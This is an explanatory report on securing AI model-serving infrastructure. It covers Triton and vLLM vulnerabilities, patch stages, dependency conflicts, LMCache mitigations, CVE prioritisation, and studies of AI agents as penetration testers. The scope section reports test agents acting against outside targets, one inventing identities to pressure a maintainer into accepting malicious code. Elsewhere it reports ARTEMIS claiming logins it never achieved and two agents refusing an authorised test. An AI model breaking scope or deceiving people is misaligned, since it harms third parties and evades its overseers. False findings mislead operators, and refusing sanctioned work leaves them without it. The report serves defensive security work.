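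Besides the models' inputs and outputs, that memory held addresses that told the backend where to find other data, and the messages between its two processes. By changing these, an attacker could corrupt other memory or feed the backend forged messages. Wiz saw more than one way to gain control of the server from there, but left out the details of this last step. An attacker who succeeded could steal the models, read users' data, alter the models' answers or move on to other machines.

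NVIDIA gave the three flaws separate CVE numbers and scores.

| CVE | Flaw | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23319 | Writing outside a permitted area of memory | 8.1 |
| CVE-2025-23320 | Exceeding the shared memory limit with a very large request | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-23334 | Reading outside a permitted area of memory | 5.9 |

None of the individual flaws scores 9 or higher, the range for "critical", yet Wiz calls the chain critical. Under version 3.1 of the scoring formula, a flaw that lets a stranger take complete control of a system over a network scores 9.8 if the attack is straightforward and 8.1 if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. One such condition is the need to know the name of the memory area, which the leak reveals. The chain as a whole therefore belongs closer to 9.8 than to the score of any single flaw, although the last step may still take considerable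 skill.

Averaging the scores would make matters worse, because the average is about 7.2. A company that fixed only critical flaws immediately would have delayed fixing all three.

Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published them on 4 August, with a fix in version 25.07. A vulnerability scanner would have missed them during those 81 days because there was no CVE to look for. A penetration tester might have noticed the odd error message, but would probably have needed to read Triton's public source code to see how an attacker could use the name it revealed. This is a reason to give testers time to read code as well as attack servers.

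### AI systems as testers

Penetration testing is slow, skilled work, and AI agents could make it cheaper and more frequent. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with AI agents on a working university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000, provided an account with a student's access rights and asked for at least ten hours of work.

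Lin and colleagues tested six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a list of tasks and starts other agents to follow up leads, sometimes eight at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each and counted only the first ten hours.

Each valid finding earned between one and eight points for severity, plus a score for technical complexity that rewarded testers for exploiting a flaw to show what an attacker could do. The complexity score was D + E if the tester exploited the flaw and D − 0.2E if they only confirmed that it was present, where D measures how hard the flaw was to detect and E how hard it was to exploit.

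| Tester | Submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, and would also have come second on severity alone, without the points for complexity. It cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour that Lin and colleagues highlight is for the GPT-5 version, which beat only half of the professionals.

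The agents and the people made different mistakes. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw, found by eight of the ten professionals, because exploiting it meant clicking through a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers would not open the page. Claude Code and MAPTA, two of the other agents, refused the task.

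The conditions were easier than in a real attack because the IT staff knew about the study and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, since most last one or two weeks. The models in the study are now well behind the best, so its scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated network built for practising attacks. It imitates the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute's earlier ranges contained a weak route for the models to find, but Zero Energy did not. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it with the security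 firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen in its ranges before. According to the institute, the best model in April 2026 had completed an easier 32-step range in only three of ten attempts.

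The test had several conditions that favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them.

- The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, though no passwords.
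- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users.

Because of the setup error, the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately. The network's small size could have helped or hindered the models, since it made the network easier to search but offered fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

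GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate on this network could be lower. With a true rate of 78%, it would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. Even that rate would be alarming, because an attempt costs only $168.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and also found a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% of each. Neither model solved any challenges in the top group, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

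Neither test used a model-serving system, and neither did Lin and colleagues, who used a university network. But an agent that can navigate an unfamiliar company network on its own can probably look for open dashboards and misplaced credentials on a GPU cluster. The practical obstacle for an operator may be getting access to such an agent. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers the less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor.

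### Keeping an AI tester within scope

A human tester who attacks the wrong company can go to prison, so most are careful. An AI agent may not respect the limits of a test in the same way. The AI Security Institute ran seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs, with internet access deliberately enabled. Some agents went beyond the range and acted against outside targets.

Mobile Europe, a trade magazine, reports 19 cases in total. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer rejected it.

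Lin and colleagues had no such incidents, perhaps because their models were weaker, but also because they watched closely. A researcher followed each agent's actions in real time while the university's IT staff monitored the network. They could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection.

The operator can put the agent behind a firewall that lets it contact only the addresses in the rules of engagement, since a prompt instruction to stay within scope is not enough. This might also have prevented the Institute's incident, though it would have made the test less realistic. Testing an engine that fetches links needs extra care, because an agent behind the firewall could still get the engine to contact outside systems.

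### When a test finds nothing

A company whose testers find nothing may conclude that its system is secure. How much the result is worth depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has a serious flaw, and d the probability that the testers would find it. After a clean result, the probability that a flaw is there is

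p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 80%. A clean result lowers that probability to about 74% if d is 30%, to about 55% if d is 70%, and to about 17% if d is 95%. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure d exactly, but they show that a clean result from a weak test should change the estimate very little.

The company in the example could call the system secure only by assuming that the scope included everything an attacker could use. For a flaw outside the scope, d is zero. The company may have left out the model vendor, the cloud provider's hosts and a forgotten LiteLLM gateway. Owners can also be wrong about what is reachable, as the Institute was about its own range.

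It would also have to assume that the testers had enough time. Attackers, as Scarfone and colleagues note, can take as long as they like. In Lin and colleagues' study, testers had ten hours for 8,000 machines, or four and a half seconds per machine. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but only one or two people found each of most of these flaws. The most successful tester found 13, so a company that hired any one of them would have missed at least 36.

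In the same study, all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw. Almost any competent tester would get into a network that vulnerable, so a clean result is good evidence that a system is not in such a bad state, but much weaker evidence that no serious flaw remains.

The tester's skill matters as much as the time allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy network, while the two Astra models broke in every time. If the Institute had tested only Sol, it might have concluded that the network was safe from AI attackers. The Institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so its failures do not show the limit of its ability. Hiring a second team with different methods can reduce the risk of false reassurance, since different testers tend to find different flaws.

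Finally, the company would have to assume that nothing relevant has changed since the test. Scarfone and colleagues suggested in 2008 that a penetration test once a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between. That looks too infrequent for AI infrastructure, where a routine update can add a new network service to an engine.

A clean test result can also go out of date when the system hasn't changed. A Triton server that passed a test in early May 2025 had the same flaws in August, but by then they had been published. An operator can't repeat a full test every week, but it can rerun the relevant part after a new engine version, a new port, a change of cloud provider or a newly published flaw in software it runs.

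## Patching: from a published fix to a protected system

An operator can learn about a flaw from a penetration test or a public advisory, but the system is no safer until somebody repairs the flaw. People call a flaw "patched" at several points during the repair, so an operator who reads that vLLM's maintainers have patched a flaw may still have weeks of work ahead.

### Five meanings of "patched"

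| State | What has happened | Why a server may still be vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the source code | A maintainer has merged the repair into the project's code | Most operators install releases, which don't contain it yet |
| Released | The project has published a version with the repair | The operator's machines still have the old version |
| Installed | The new files are on the machine's disk | The running program loaded the old code when it started |
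| Running | The operator has restarted the service on the new version | The repair may be incomplete |
| Verified | Someone has repeated the attack and it failed | A variant that nobody tried may still work |

In vLLM, a fix can wait two weeks or more between merging and release. The project has aimed for a release every other week since November 2025 (Luu, 2026, *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*). On the Monday of a release week, the release manager picks the recent state of the code that did best in automated tests. Developers can add further changes until Wednesday, then only fixes for problems in the release itself. The team postpones a release that fails its tests. Versions 0.18.0 to 0.21.0 came out 14, 24 and 18 days apart (vLLM, 2026). While a fix waits, anyone, including attackers, can read it in the public code.

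A patch can be installed without being in use, which is easy to miss. Python loads a program's code into memory when the program starts, so replacing the files on disk has no effect on a server that is already running. A scanner that reads the disk will report the new version while the server still runs the old code. Likewise, downloading a new container image doesn't replace a running container.

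### Finding every copy

An operator first has to find every copy of the faulty library. The inventory may list vLLM where an engineer installed it directly, but vLLM also comes inside other companies' products. For the video flaw, CVE-2026-22778, NVD lists copies in Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.3 and Red Hat OpenShift AI 2.25, each with its own patched build. These builds have numbers like 1782352847, so a search for 0.14.1, vLLM's own patched version, would miss them.

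Repackaged copies can also arrive late. Intel's *vLLM*, a list of the company's container images, dates its image of version 0.21.0 to 26 June 2026, 42 days after the original release. Anyone who relied on Intel's image had to wait that long for any fixes in that release.

### Version conflicts

The new version also has to work with everything else on the machine. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running general programs on its GPUs, and each generation needs a sufficiently recent GPU driver. vLLM 0.20.0 switched its default build to CUDA 13.0 and moved to PyTorch 2.11, which its release notes call a "breaking change for environment dependency".

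If an operator running vLLM 0.19.1 needs a security fix from 0.25.0, the default build of the new version may require a newer GPU driver. Replacing the driver would interrupt every container on the machine, because they all share the host's driver. vLLM also publishes builds for the older CUDA 12.9, so an operator who knows to choose one can avoid replacing the driver.

Upgrading to vLLM 0.25.0 to stop attackers from crashing the server can create other problems. According to its release notes, that version dropped support for several model families, including Baichuan, Aquila and Grok. A company that serves one of those models may have to switch models or copy the fix into its older version of vLLM. Version 0.25.0 could also fail to start on machines without the video library FFmpeg, even if the service never used the component that needed it. vLLM fixed this in 0.25.1.

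Sometimes two security fixes conflict. Version 5.3.0 of the Transformers library fixed CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that let a model's settings file run code. But vLLM 0.21.0 cannot be installed alongside any Transformers version from 5.0 to 5.5.0. It can be installed with later versions or with version 4 releases from 4.56.0 onward, but those version 4 releases all have the flaw. An operator who asked for exactly 5.3.0 would get an error message, and going back to version 4 would resolve the error but leave the server vulnerable. The safe choice is a version after 5.5.0, but neither the error message nor the advisory makes this obvious.

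### Checking answers and speed

An update can also make a model slower or less accurate without causing an error. Luu describes how this happened with vLLM 0.20.0, which needed two emergency patches by 10 May 2026. One fault broke OpenAI's gpt-oss models when an operator split a model across several NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. The other made DeepSeek V4 much slower on another type of NVIDIA hardware. The release had passed vLLM's automated tests, which did not then run these models from start to finish on that hardware.

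The project now runs such tests every night and on every release candidate. They measure how long users wait for the first token and for each later one, how accurately the model answers mathematics and science questions, and whether it calls tools correctly. In July 2026, the tests covered 17 combinations of model and hardware. vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator, so most operators can't assume that anyone has tested their combination.

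An operator can run a smaller test of the same kind by giving the old and new versions the same questions on the same hardware. The answers don't have to match word for word, since small rounding differences can change the wording, but the share of correct answers should stay about the same. The number of questions matters a great deal. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its score on 200 questions is

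√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or about two percentage points. A real drop of one point would be lost in the noise. With 2,000 questions the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. Reading the individual answers that changed from right to wrong is often more informative than the total, especially if they have something in common, such as long prompts or pictures.

### Rollout and restart

Operators usually introduce a new version in stages, starting with one server and a small share of the traffic. If errors and delays stay normal, they upgrade the rest. This limits the damage from a bad release, but servers still running the old version remain vulnerable. Going back to the old version after a problem also brings the flaw back. Having a mitigation in place before the rollout starts helps operators avoid choosing between a broken service and a vulnerable one.

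Restarting a GPU server takes longer than restarting an ordinary web server. The operator first stops sending it new requests and lets the current ones finish. The engine then reloads the model's weights into GPU memory and starts with an empty KV cache, so it answers more slowly at first.

The other servers must carry the load in the meantime. If N servers each run at a fraction u of their capacity, removing one raises the load on the rest to

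uN / (N − 1).

If one of eight servers running at 80% goes offline for an update, the other seven would have to run at about 91%. At 90%, they would have to run at 103%, so some users would have to wait or the operator would have to rent another server. Companies try to keep expensive GPUs busy, which leaves little room for updates. Software can automate the update sequence. The llm-d project (2026), which provides a framework for running inference engines across many machines, announced upgrades without downtime in version 1.0 in October 2026. An operator whose GPUs are all fully loaded would probably still need extra capacity.

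### Verifying the repair

Public records sometimes disagree about which version repaired a flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) describes a flaw in the function vLLM uses to read video. The function normally accepts at most 32 frames, but it ignored this limit for one format, so an attacker could exhaust the server's memory by sending thousands of frames in a single request. The entry gives 0.19.0 as the repaired version. In June 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) described the same flaw under a different CVE number, CVE-2026-5497, and listed versions "0.8.0 and later" as vulnerable, a range that includes 0.19.0.

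The repair in 0.19.0 may have been incomplete, or the newer entry may just lack an end version. In either case, a scanner that compares version numbers could flag a current server. The operator can test whether the repair works by sending a replica a request with too many frames and watching its memory.

Developers also sometimes fix one instance of a mistake and miss another. vLLM lets users require that an answer match a text pattern, and some malicious patterns take so long to process that they tie up the server. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists one such flaw as a "missed sibling" of CVE-2026-55574. One of the several components vLLM can use to enforce these patterns still had no time limit.

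### Dependencies, copies and pinned versions

An operator may never have heard of the package that needs updating. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746* describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 that involves Starlette, a Python library for web servers. Starlette isn't on vLLM's list of requirements, but it is installed as a transitive dependency because vLLM needs FastAPI, which needs Starlette. An operator who checked only that list would wrongly conclude that Starlette was not installed.

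Copied code, such as the vLLM file in SGLang, is harder to find because package managers don't record it. Operators can either rely on a security company like Oligo to notice the copy or search their own code for distinctive lines from the faulty file.

Many teams also pin versions, telling the package manager to install only one specific version of a package. For example, vLLM 0.21.0 requires exactly PyTorch 2.11.0. If PyTorch published a security fix as 2.11.1, an operator would have to override the requirement or wait for a new vLLM release.

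Luu gives a good reason for pinning. Before vLLM pinned the packages in its tests, a test could pass on Monday and fail on Wednesday, and developers would spend hours searching their own changes for the cause. In one case, the cause was a new version of FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, which the system had installed automatically. The team now pins everything, including transitive dependencies, but periodically updates the pins and runs the full set of tests each time. Pinning is dangerous only if nobody does these updates and tests. It also gives some protection against malicious releases.

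Maintainers can help users who pin versions by also fixing older release lines. On 6 December 2026, OffSeq reported a critical flaw that lets strangers read files through LiteLLM. Fixed versions exist in four release lines, from 1.103 to 1.106, so an operator on 1.104 can move to 1.104.8 and avoid most of the risk of a larger upgrade.

### How outdated are the dependencies of AI projects?

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code that developers published with 52 open language models. They read the import statements in each repository and found 482 different Python packages, 94 of them part of Python itself. They collected 890 known vulnerabilities in those packages from a database run by the security company Snyk.

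The vulnerabilities had existed for a median of 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues count from the release of the first affected version, so the result depends on how accurately the database records where a flaw began. If an analyst marks every early version as affected without checking, the flaw can look older than it is. This may have happened often, since among packages with known flaws a median of 87.5% of versions are listed as affected. The comparison with Python is also uncertain, because a later study has had more time to catch old flaws.

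Patching can't protect anyone during those months because the people who would fix the flaw don't know about it. The other results concern what happens afterwards. Among the repositories with a file listing the packages to install, 75.8% listed at least one vulnerable version. Liu and colleagues say 30 repositories had such a file, but no whole number out of 30 gives 75.8%. The percentage does match 25 out of 33, and the sample is small either way.

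Most of the 52 repositories had no visible record of responding to a vulnerability. Only nine (17.3%) had an accepted change related to one, and most of those changes updated a dependency. When maintainers did update a package, half of the updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release.

Many of these repositories hold research code, and on average they date from 2021, so they are a poor guide to how well a company maintains its production servers. They do show what an engineer is likely to install by following a model's setup instructions without checking the version numbers.

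### Does the flaw affect this project?

A project can list a vulnerable version in its requirements file without being exploitable, because it may never call the faulty function. Checking this by hand is slow. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated the check for defects in machine-learning libraries in *DepRadar*. They note that frequent upgrades to these libraries are often impractical because an update can break compatibility or require expensive retraining.

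One example is a wrong default in Transformers for the scaling factor in the attention formula, 1/√d. It affected only people who used Huawei's Ascend chips, turned on a fast attention routine called Flash Attention 2 and did not set the factor themselves. OpenEMMA, an open-source self-driving project, met all three conditions. The error caused no crash, and OpenEMMA's developers did not know about it.

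DepRadar uses four AI agents. The first reads the maintainers' discussion of a fix, and the second reads the changed code. The third combines their findings into a list of conditions that trigger the defect, described in terms of functions and settings that a user of the library would see. The fourth checks whether a particular project meets those conditions. Conventional program analysis then confirms that the functions and settings the fourth agent names appear in the project, in case the language model invented them.

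Gao and colleagues tested DepRadar on 122 projects that use the libraries. It found 90% of the affected projects, and 80% of the projects it flagged were affected. In a separate test on Megatron, a library for training large models, it found 12 affected programs, which developers confirmed.

These defects were ordinary bugs, such as wrong results and wasted memory. Security flaws may be harder to judge, because they are often triggered by input from outsiders, and the project's code gives little indication of what that input might be. A tool that misses one affected project in ten is useful for deciding where to look first, but an operator should not treat its results as grounds for leaving a vulnerable version in place permanently.

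### Fixes that precede the announcement

Operators often wait for a CVE before they upgrade, and by then the fix may have been available for months. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reported CVE-2026-116177 on 26 October 2026. The flaw exposes vLLM to decompression bombs, small image files that unpack into enormous pictures. The image library Pillow limits the number of pixels to prevent this, but vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL model family changed that limit for the whole program. An unauthenticated attacker could then use a crafted image to exhaust the server's memory and bring down the service. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5 and affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x.

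vLLM 0.25.0 was available by 12 July, at least 106 days before Ferris wrote that vLLM had patched the flaw "this week". Its release notes list "Prevent image decompression-bomb OOM denial of service", which probably refers to this flaw ("OOM" means "out of memory"), with four other security changes, none of which has a CVE number. According to vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*, that version was out by 29 August, so a company that installed it then had the repair about two months before it could have read about the flaw.

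vLLM has had other gaps of this kind. The table also includes flaws from NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026). Attackers can use any of the three to disrupt a server, but not to take it over.

| Flaw | Repaired version | Available | Flaw published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-56340 | 0.13.0 | 19 December 2025 | 20 June 2026 | 183 days |
| CVE-2026-116177 | 0.25.0 | By 12 July 2026 | 26 October 2026 | At least 106 days |
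| CVE-2026-71486 | 0.26.0 | By 25 July 2026 | 17 August 2026 | At least 23 days |

A reasonable argument for releasing a fix before publishing details of the flaw is that people who update regularly receive the fix before most attackers hear about the problem. If maintainers published the details on the day of the release, everyone would be vulnerable while they tested and installed the fix.

But the fix is public from the start, and an attacker can learn roughly what to try from the release note for the image flaw. Delaying the CVE by a few weeks gives operators time to upgrade. After three months, most of those who update regularly have done so, and most of those still on an old version are waiting for a warning. Scanners that look up CVE numbers could not have given them one during any of the gaps in the table. vLLM's maintainers would do better to publish the CVE a few weeks after the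 release.

The practical answer for operators is to upgrade on a schedule and read the security section of every release note. This is demanding with vLLM, which went from version 0.21.0 in May 2026 to 0.33.0 by 3 November. A company that upgrades every three months therefore skips about five releases at a time.

### The speed of attack

In April 2026, the maintainers of LMDeploy, an open-source toolkit for serving language models, published an advisory for CVE-2026-33626. Attackers exploited the flaw about 13 hours later. The maintainers in Liu and colleagues' study, who were among the more active, took about 11 days for half of their updates, roughly 20 times as long.

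An operator could hardly have completed all the steps above in 13 hours. An advisory published in the evening leaves one working day at most, and vLLM's automated tests alone take one to two hours per run. Most flaws do not need such a fast response, and deciding which do is a separate problem. For those that do, the operator can restrict access within the first hour, then install the patch after at least a short test.

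Attack code for a flaw is sometimes public before a fix is available. *CVE-2026-9540* (2026), an entry published by the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL, describes a flaw that lets a remote attacker make vLLM 0.19.0 unavailable. When CIRCL published the entry on 26 May 2026, working attack code was already public, and no maintainer had yet accepted the proposed fix.

### LMCache and protection without a patch

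LMCache stores KV caches so that inference engines can reuse them. It can run as a separate server that engines on several machines share. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in that server with a severity score of 9.8. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the server accepts ZeroMQ messages without authentication and unpickles part of each message before checking its type, so an attacker can run code with a single message.

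The LMCache flaw had been in every release since version 0.3.9 in October 2025. On the day of the disclosure, no fixed version existed, and the flaw was still in the development code. Upgrading to vLLM 0.30.0 fixed a related bug, CVE-2026-105756, which let a malformed request crash an engine connected to LMCache, but it did not fix the flaw in LMCache itself.

The most complete protection is to stop using the shared server, because a copy of LMCache that runs inside a single vLLM process never opens the vulnerable port. Machines can then no longer reuse each other's cached results through that server, so they have to process more text again. An operator who needs the shared cache has to combine several weaker measures.

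**Private addresses.** By default, the LMCache server accepts connections only from its own machine. An operator can open it to other machines by giving it an address they can reach. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, makes the server listen on every network connection. The operator can instead restrict it to a private network that contains only the GPU machines. JFrog warns that any machine that can still connect can run code on the server, so an attacker who breaks into one GPU machine can also take over the cache server.

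**Authentication.** LMCache has no login option for this port, but an operator can send the traffic through an encrypted tunnel that admits only machines with a key. An intruder on one of those machines could still use its key. Authentication is also a weak defence on a public service, where every customer has a valid key. Any customer can exploit CVE-2026-71486 in vLLM, for example, even though it requires a login. The vLLM video attack bypassed the key check.

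**Limits on outgoing traffic.** A firewall can stop the cache server from contacting anything except the engines it works with. This doesn't prevent the attacker's code from running, but it makes downloading further tools or sending out stolen data harder. The attacker can still damage the server and attack the machines that the server is allowed to contact. Attackers can also send instructions through permitted websites. The second ShadowRay campaign used GitLab and GitHub, which many companies have to allow because their developers need them.

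**Least privilege** means giving a program only the access rights it needs. In LMCache's official containers, the server runs as root, the account with full rights, so an attacker who takes it over gets those rights inside the container. An operator can instead run the server under a restricted account and keep cloud credentials away from it. The attacker would still control whatever the server can use, including cached data from users' conversations.

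These measures work less well against flaws that can be exploited through ordinary requests. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* recommends restricting network access, which is feasible for a company's internal assistant but not for a public service. For the video frame flaw, *CVE-2026-5497* says that no available mitigation meets Red Hat's standards for ease of use, wide applicability and stability. An individual operator may still have an option that wouldn't suit everyone, such as rejecting video at the gateway if the company doesn't need it. For the image flaw, Ferris similarly advises requiring a login and limiting which clients may send images.

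Neither a patch nor a mitigation removes an attacker who has already got in. JFrog's advisory gives operators no way to tell whether somebody has attacked their LMCache server. If the port was ever open to untrusted machines, the cautious response is to rebuild the server from a clean image and replace every key it held.

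## Deciding which vulnerabilities to patch first

Every update takes staff time and often spare GPUs, so a team rebuilding a cache server can't also test a new inference engine, gateway and GPU driver in the same week. In 2026, new flaws appeared faster than most teams could read about them.

### The volume of new flaws

Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The August figure is about 346 a day. If deciding whether a flaw matters takes ten minutes, seven people working eight hours a day, including weekends, would fall slightly behind on those decisions alone.

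Attackers exploit very few disclosed vulnerabilities. They exploited 141 in eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. But even at January's rate of disclosure, eight months would have brought some 40,000 new vulnerabilities, and 141 is about 0.35% of that. An operator who knew which ones attackers would choose could ignore nearly all the rest.

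By VulnCheck's count, the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 in November. For comparison, the notes to CISA's 2021 directive *BOD 22-01* put the whole National Vulnerability Database at just over 160,000. Steady growth at the pace Google measured would bring the year's total to about 100,000 by the end of November, which fits VulnCheck's count fairly well.

Yearly counts of vulnerabilities often disagree. A CVE number contains the year it was reserved, so a flaw numbered 2025 may be published in 2026, and analysts differ on which year to count it in. Some also include withdrawn entries or flaws that never got a CVE. Counts of exploited flaws vary more, because they depend on what each analyst accepts as evidence. One analyst may count an attempt against a decoy server, while another counts only attacks on real victims. CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalogue only if it has a CVE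 number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy.

AI is part of the reason for the growth. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they discover. A tool that can read a large codebase quickly will find old mistakes that no human had time to look for, so a rise in disclosures doesn't necessarily mean software is getting worse.

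VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered, which is higher than the 0.35% above. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of exploitation, so they don't show that the flaws AI finds are more dangerous than the ones people find. Most AI-discovered flaws are also recent, and attackers have had little time to use them. For now there is no good reason to raise or lower a flaw's priority because an AI system found it.

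### Severity, likelihood and risk

A flaw's severity, which CVSS measures, is how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it allows. Likelihood of exploitation is the chance that attackers will use the flaw within a given period. Risk to a particular organisation depends on the chance of a successful attack on its own systems and on what it would lose.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, as OffSeq's entry on a LiteLLM flaw explains (*CVE-2026-84377*, 2026). The score covers attacks anywhere in the world, so a score of 5% does not mean that a given company has a 5% chance of a break-in. The KEV catalogue, by contrast, records only past attacks.

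The three measures can rank the same flaws quite differently, as they do for three flaws in LiteLLM. The scores come from OffSeq, the CVE Program, CVELogic's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026) and CraftedSignal's *LiteLLM MCP Authentication Bypass via OAuth2 Passthrough Fallback* (2026).

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | 8.7 | 27.19% | None in its CVE record of July 2026 |
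| CVE-2026-59822 | 8.2 | 0.52% | In KEV since 2 September 2026 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | 6.5 | 0.5% | None known on 1 December 2026 |

Attackers exploited CVE-2026-59822 even though its EPSS score was only about half a percent. The score may still have been right, because about one in 200 flaws with that score should be exploited within a month. But a low EPSS score is a poor reason to leave a flaw unpatched indefinitely. CVE-2026-35029 scored higher than about 98% of all CVEs, although nobody had recorded an attack.

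None of the three measures takes account of what an organisation stands to lose. Suppose the chance of a successful attack is 20% for a test server that would cost $5,000 to rebuild, and 1% for a gateway whose stolen keys would cost $2 million. The expected losses are

0.20 × $5,000 = $1,000 and 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000,

so the gateway should come first, even though an attack on it is much less likely. These numbers are invented, and few companies could estimate the real ones well. Most use a short list of yes-or-no questions instead.

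### The four questions in BOD 26-04

The US government adopted such a list on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive that federal agencies must follow, sets deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities based on the answers to four questions.

- **Exposure:** can people outside reach the affected machine over a public network?
- **KEV status:** is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
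- **Automation:** can an attacker automate every step of the attack, from finding a target to exploiting it?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total control of the affected system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for individual CVEs. An agency has to answer the exposure question for each of its machines.

The previous directive, BOD 22-01, covered only flaws in the KEV catalogue. It usually allowed 14 days to fix them, or six months for flaws with CVE numbers from before 2021, regardless of what the machine did. Under BOD 26-04, the deadline for a KEV flaw also depends on the other answers, and flaws outside the catalogue have deadlines too.

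Accounts of the directive differ on when an agency has only three days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability scanners, gives agencies three days to fix every KEV flaw that allows total control. A legal alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), mentions the three-day deadline only for flaws that meet all four conditions. The directive's Table 1 settles this, and CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations from that table. They reduce to the following.

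| Questions answered "yes" (or "total" for impact) | Deadline |
|---|---|
| KEV and total impact, plus exposure, automation or both | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Exposure and automation, plus either KEV or total impact | 3 days |
| KEV alone, or KEV with one other | 14 days |
| Exposure with either automation or total impact | 14 days |
| Exposure alone, automation alone, or automation with total impact | 60 days |
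| Total impact alone, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

Any three of the four conditions are therefore enough for the three-day deadline. Tenable's rule is wrong for a KEV flaw that gives attackers total control of an unexposed machine but can't be automated, because the deadline for such a flaw is 14 days. The legal alert's description is too narrow, because four other combinations also have the three-day deadline.

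Forensic triage means checking whether somebody has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when a flaw is added to the KEV catalogue. Within two hours, a federal agency decides whether triage is necessary. It spends the rest of the first day preserving evidence and patching and containing the affected systems. It spends the second day looking for signs of intrusion and the third writing a report. Staff should collect the evidence before they install the patch, because a restart erases whatever an intruder left in memory.

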